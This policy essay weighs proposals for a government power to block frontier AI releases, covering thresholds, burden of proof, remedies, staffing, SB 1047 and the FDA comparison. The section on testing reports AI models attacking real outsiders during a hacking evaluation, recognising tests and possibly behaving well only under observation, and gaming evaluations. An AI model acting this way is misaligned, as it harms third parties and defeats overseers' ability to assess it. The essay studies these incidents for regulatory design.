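American drafters must also decide what happens to state law. OpenAI would have federal law preempt state rules on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the functions that law covers. Khan worries that if Congress displaces California's SB 53 before CAISI has working tests, developers will for a while face neither state nor federal rules.

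### What finding justifies action

Under Anthropic's framework, any one of four findings would let the agency act:

- The developer has not completed and published the required system cards (reports on a model's abilities and safeguards), risk reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
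- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with safeguards. The harm must fall under biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, or automated research that could worsen these.

One optional safeguard, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This protects developers from an arbitrary or political decision. But if CAISI found a grave danger that the hired evaluator had missed, the agency could act only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. A drafter who wants government testing to matter should add a serious finding by CAISI to the grounds for action.

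Licensing requires the developer to show that a model is safe, rather than requiring the regulator to show that it is dangerous. This suits risks that testers may fail to detect, which were part of the original argument for regulation. But a developer can hardly prove that a model lacks an ability no one knows how to measure, so a regulator might approve nothing or accept weak evidence, depending on how strict it is.

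Under Anthropic's October draft, according to TechSpot, the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. TechSpot mocked this threshold, remarking that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently would not count. The evaluator would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report a risk that met this threshold to the Commerce Department. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies" for Congress to act on and represented the framework the company had promoted since June.

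That objection has a reasonable answer. The figures mirror California law, every threshold excludes something just below it, and Anthropic's framework would leave developers open to ordinary lawsuits for smaller harms. Proof is the bigger difficulty, because an evaluator can show that a model breaks into test networks, but a judge would have to decide how likely someone is to use it to cause a billion dollars of damage.

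### What happens if testing is late

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have a statutory deadline. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would prevent the agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI is most overloaded, and proposes a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

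Licensing has the opposite default, because a model without a licence stays off the market however long the regulator takes. ControlAI's proposal would soften this with automatic approval for new applications of a licensed model that closely resemble approved ones.

Anthropic's framework has no waiting period. Evaluators review a developer's risk reports, which appear at least every six months, so a model could reach the public before any outsider had assessed it. A missing or rushed evaluation would count as a violation afterwards. Khan's extension seems the best compromise for a law that requires testing before release, if the law limits how long the extension lasts and lets the agency use it only once per model.

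### Remedies and appeals

Anthropic lists three remedies: fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Under this wording, the ordinary ban applies to the developer's next model, so a dangerous model already in use stays available unless the case is extreme. This power is weaker than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. A drafter who wants to stop the model under examination should say so in the text.

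The law could also offer milder measures. Anderljung and colleagues note that deployment with extra safeguards may often be the right response to a risk. An agency that could order a limited release, or a fix by a certain date, would less often have to choose between a fine and a shutdown. None of these remedies can recall the parameters of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them, so for such models the check has to come before publication. The Commons committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards.

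Anthropic proposes expedited judicial review and a duty to hold models of equal capability to the same standard. In an emergency, the agency could impose a provisional remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. These rules would have given Anthropic a quick hearing in June. ControlAI's plan describes no appeal process, which is a serious omission because the body it proposes could order a shutdown.

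### Development as well as release

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed the same day that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

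These proposals deal with a danger that a power over deployment misses, which is that a company could use a model internally, without ever releasing it, to build its successor. Burnham told MPs that day that UK AISI had written to warn him that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. A drafter must therefore decide whether the power covers internal deployment. ControlAI's training licence would apply even earlier. The group also drafted a British bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a similar ban, with 20-year prison sentences for developers who ignore it.

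### A worked example

Suppose a firm with $2 billion in annual AI revenue trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP. An independent evaluator finds a significant risk that the model could enable a catastrophic cyberattack, even with its safeguards on. The table compares the outcome for this model with the outcome for an equally dangerous one trained with 8×10^24 FLOP.

| Design | 3×10^25 FLOP | 8×10^24 FLOP |
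|---|---|---|
| Voluntary US order | The firm may offer the model for review and may release it whatever the result | Same, because the order looks at cyber abilities |
| OpenAI's blueprint | If the model is among the most capable, CAISI must test it; the firm publishes the findings and may release it | Same, because the blueprint sets no compute figure |
| Anthropic's framework | The agency may seek fines, a ban on further models or, in an extreme case, limits on this one | Not covered |
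| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not covered, because the threshold is 10^26 FLOP | Not covered |
| UK committee's plan | A regulator could restrict or halt the model in Britain | Same, unless Parliament adds a compute threshold |

The British result depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, since the first gap the committee identified is that acceptable harm has not been defined. A British order would also leave the model available in other countries. Under Anthropic's October draft, the evaluator would report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to persuade a judge that the possible damage reached the threshold.

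In the second case, the evaluator's finding is the same, but Anthropic's framework no longer applies because the firm used about a quarter of the compute. A drafter could avoid this by treating 10^25 FLOP as a presumption and letting the agency designate a smaller model based on a test result. Smaller developers might then not learn that the law covers them until after they have trained the model.

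## How a power to block could fail, and what its supporters reply

Any agency that can stop a release will sometimes stop a harmless model and sometimes pass a dangerous one. Nobody knows the real error rates for frontier models, but suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The agency would stop four dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones, and let one dangerous model through. Even with a fairly accurate test, most of its orders would be mistakes, because harmless models are so much more common.

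Companies complain about false alarms immediately, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, but a missed danger may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. An agency that learned mainly from complaints would probably become lenient, then too cautious after the first disaster.

### Models that recognise the test

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs the model acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's researchers then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common this was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so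 in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

Given those figures, an agency might block Mythos 5 and approve its successors. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it identifies a possible test may behave differently in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from recognizing possible tests and how much from better training. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

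Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may do things it would refuse to do to real people. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results it was given were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of part of their analysis. They still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model says it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 had said that a real person was simulated.

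A good score can also mislead for simpler reasons. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but the obstacles it mentioned were mostly practical, and its more capable successors did attack. Testers also can't just ask the model what it would do, because Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, it said attacking would harm a real person.

Better disguised tests would help, but in UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, every model tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use when prompted to. Reading a model's reasoning will not reveal every case where it recognizes a test, since Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that awareness of being tested is "not always verbalized".

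### What a regulator would do with an uncertain verdict

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gave expert advice under these conditions in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concludes that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It calls Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

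A regulator could use that review to justify either blocking or allowing deployment, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Under licensing, the developer must prove the model is safe, so the review is a reason to refuse. It becomes a reason to allow release under Anthropic's framework, where the agency must show a significant risk. Legislators will therefore often determine whether a model is released when they decide who has the burden of proof.

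A published verdict that can be appealed could also be hard to defend. In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. A judge would have to hear such evidence in private, and a company could offer a reasonable alternative reading of it.

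An agency deciding whether to allow a release would also lack evidence from public use of the model. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use.

Supporters can reply that finding a dangerous ability in a test is usually more informative than not finding one. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has the skill to do so, but a model that fails may lack the skill, be hiding it or need better instructions. This supports a power to block a model when a test clearly finds such an ability more than it supports a licence that certifies safety. If a result is doubtful, the agency could run a second test or allow a limited release, so that a false alarm would delay a product by weeks instead of stopping it. This reply works best for cyber and biological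 abilities and less well for loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests.

### Too few testers

UK AISI's technical staff outnumber the EU's evaluation unit by roughly three to one. Congress set aside up to $10 million for US AISI for fiscal year 2024, far less than UK AISI's annual budget. Two UK AISI publications on model behaviour from 2026 name twelve models from Anthropic and OpenAI alone, and each release may need separate tests for cyberattack, biology, safeguards and loss of control. For comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

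If several developers submit models at once, testing could delay releases for months or, under a deadline, become a formality. Suppose an institute has two teams, each test takes one team six weeks, and five developers submit models in the same week. The last test would start after 12 weeks and end after 18. If the law instead gave the institute 30 days to test all five, each model would get only 12 days of one team's time.

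Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, an overloaded AI agency would approve many models in the last days before its deadlines, and those models would be more likely to cause incidents.

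The best reply is that a queue is a problem of money and design. Drug companies have paid the FDA fees since 1992 in return for target review times, and a handful of frontier developers could easily pay for a few hundred testers. The fees should not depend on the verdict. The agency could also reserve full tests for models with large gains in ability and give minor updates a short check. But even with enough money, it takes time to hire experienced testers and build secure facilities, and the July incident showed that even the best-funded institute had to rebuild its test environment. If a legislature grants the power before funding the staff, it should expect either long queues or careless approvals.

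### Danger outside the release

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Its staff "heavily used" the model for writing software, producing training data and other engineering tasks (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). An order against its release would not have affected that work or prevented the model's theft. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug sits on a shelf and endangers almost nobody, while someone could steal or copy an unreleased model and use it.

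Outsiders can examine internal models if companies allow it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. A law could make this access compulsory. Blocking internal use would be more intrusive, because it would also interrupt safety research on the model, and harder to police, because no product launch would alert the agency. Computing providers could report very large training runs, but those reports would not show what a company later does with the model.

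For open-weight models, even a test before publication covers only the version submitted. Anyone can then train the model further or connect it to new tools, and either can change the risk. The agency should therefore test what a skilled user could turn the model into.

A national blocking order can stop a foreign company from selling its model in that country and local firms from hosting it, but it cannot stop people from downloading weights published abroad. Opponents therefore argue that an American veto would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up, and that the world would end up with models no Western agency had tested. OpenAI, for example, told the White House in March 2025 that America's lead was narrow and shrinking.

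Supporters can answer that China already requires clearance before a public launch, although that check was not designed to catch catastrophic risks. They can also point to drug regulation. According to Carpenter and Ezell, Europe long had weaker drug rules than the United States, then moved towards the stricter American standard instead of weakening it. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that common minimum rules matter more for AI than for medicines, because harm from a model can spread across borders.

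The argument about competition is strong against a long routine queue, which would delay every American model, but much weaker against a rare emergency stop. A company whose release is on hold would lose customers and revenue, but it could continue its research with the model. Opponents therefore cannot easily argue both that a block leaves internal use unrestricted and that it gives China the technological lead.

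### Protection for incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the agency meant to supervise them, or use its rules against their competitors. Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), arguing that some company leaders calling for regulation would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source developers.

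Large AI companies could plausibly capture the agency that regulates them. A rich company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluations over many customers, lend its experts to the agency and suggest tests that its own models pass. Regulators may also come to prefer a concentrated industry. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval systems may work partly because only a few companies need watching. Signs of capture would include tests that closely resemble the leading companies' own, staff moving frequently between the agency and those companies, and repeated approvals for incumbents while newcomers wait.

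Supporters reply that high thresholds exempt small firms, and the financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly all of them. This answers the complaint about paperwork but does not fully answer open-source developers, because many of them build on models that large companies publish. If the law made Meta unwilling to publish its models, a start-up that built on them would suffer even if the law did not cover it. Thresholds can also fall later, and a successful start-up would cross them just as it became a serious competitor.

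### California's SB 1047

California came close to testing these arguments with SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and build in a way to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

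Developers judged their own models and could release them without an official's approval. The state attorney general could take them to court. Early versions would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to which developers would certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic. They removed the new office and the threat of perjury, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The attorney general could no longer seek damages for poor safety practices before any harm or imminent threat, but could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. The bill therefore kept a narrow power to block, with a judge making the decision.

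The companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic had offered to support it if it was changed, and after the amendments Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that state rules could drive talent away. Meta also opposed it, warning that it would discourage companies from publishing open models, because companies could not control what others did with those models. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against it as well. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it.

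Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the simplest theory of capture, that incumbents want regulation to keep others out. Their opposition does not rule out later capture, and SB 1047 was not a licensing bill. The veto also exposed an unavoidable conflict for drafters. Investors feared that the bill would reach too far, while the governor thought it covered too few models, so raising the thresholds would ease the investors' objection but strengthen the governor's.

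### The comparison with drug approval

People who want a power to block often point to the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell call its system approval regulation, in which a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. For a drug, the company tests a molecule on animals, then on people in trials of increasing size, and submits the results in a large dossier. The burden is on the maker, who cannot sell the drug until the FDA agrees. Companies also have a reason to behave well, because their future profits depend on the next approval.

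Several conditions make this possible, and frontier AI meets them unevenly:

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A registered molecule | A model whose risk changes with further training, tools and safeguards |
| Agreed trials | Established trial phases and known harms, such as liver damage | Unsettled tests for harms that may have no precedent |
| Measurable risk | Large samples of patients and tested statistical methods | Few or no past catastrophes from which to estimate a probability |
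| Visible developers and tests | Registered trials and regular reporting | A few well-known leading companies, but much private testing |
| Enforcement | Doctors, insurers and drug agencies help to detect unapproved products | Copies, modified versions and foreign models can escape control |

Carpenter and Ezell regard measurement and enforcement as the greatest obstacles, but say explicitly that they have not shown these obstacles to be insurmountable. The FDA gained its present powers gradually. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became mandatory only in 1962. AI regulators could likewise begin with reporting and testing, and tighten the rules as the tests improve. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this plan, because the first severe accident might leave no chance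 to learn from it.

Cotra was not responding to the paper, but her September 2026 account suggests that the measurement gap remained two years later, at least for loss of control. The FDA analogy is therefore more useful as a guide to general design (compulsory tests, a burden on the maker, monitoring after release) than as a reason to expect FDA-level confidence. The FDA's experience also shows a risk of conditional approvals. One study cited by Carpenter and Ezell found that five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI agency that approves a model on condition of later testing should set a date when the approval lapses.

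### What the public says it wants

Polls show broad support for compulsory safety rules. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 87% supported a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release. In a late 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product judged to pose a risk of serious harm to the public. That question comes closest to a power to block, although it concerns products in use rather than models awaiting release.

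In an April and May 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of 3,128 American adults wanted government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is better evidence than answers to a question that mentions no trade-off, but Gallup did not ask whether an agency should be able to veto a particular model.

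The wording of a poll can reverse its result. In August 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. It found 70% in favour and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new state agency and could lead to billions of dollars in fines for small start-ups. It found 28% in favour and 46% against. Few respondents can have known the bill well enough to correct either description.

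These answers give legislators good reason to believe that voters would accept compulsory testing. But legislators can learn little from them about who should decide, how strong the evidence must be, or whether voters would still approve after an agency switched off a model they used every day.
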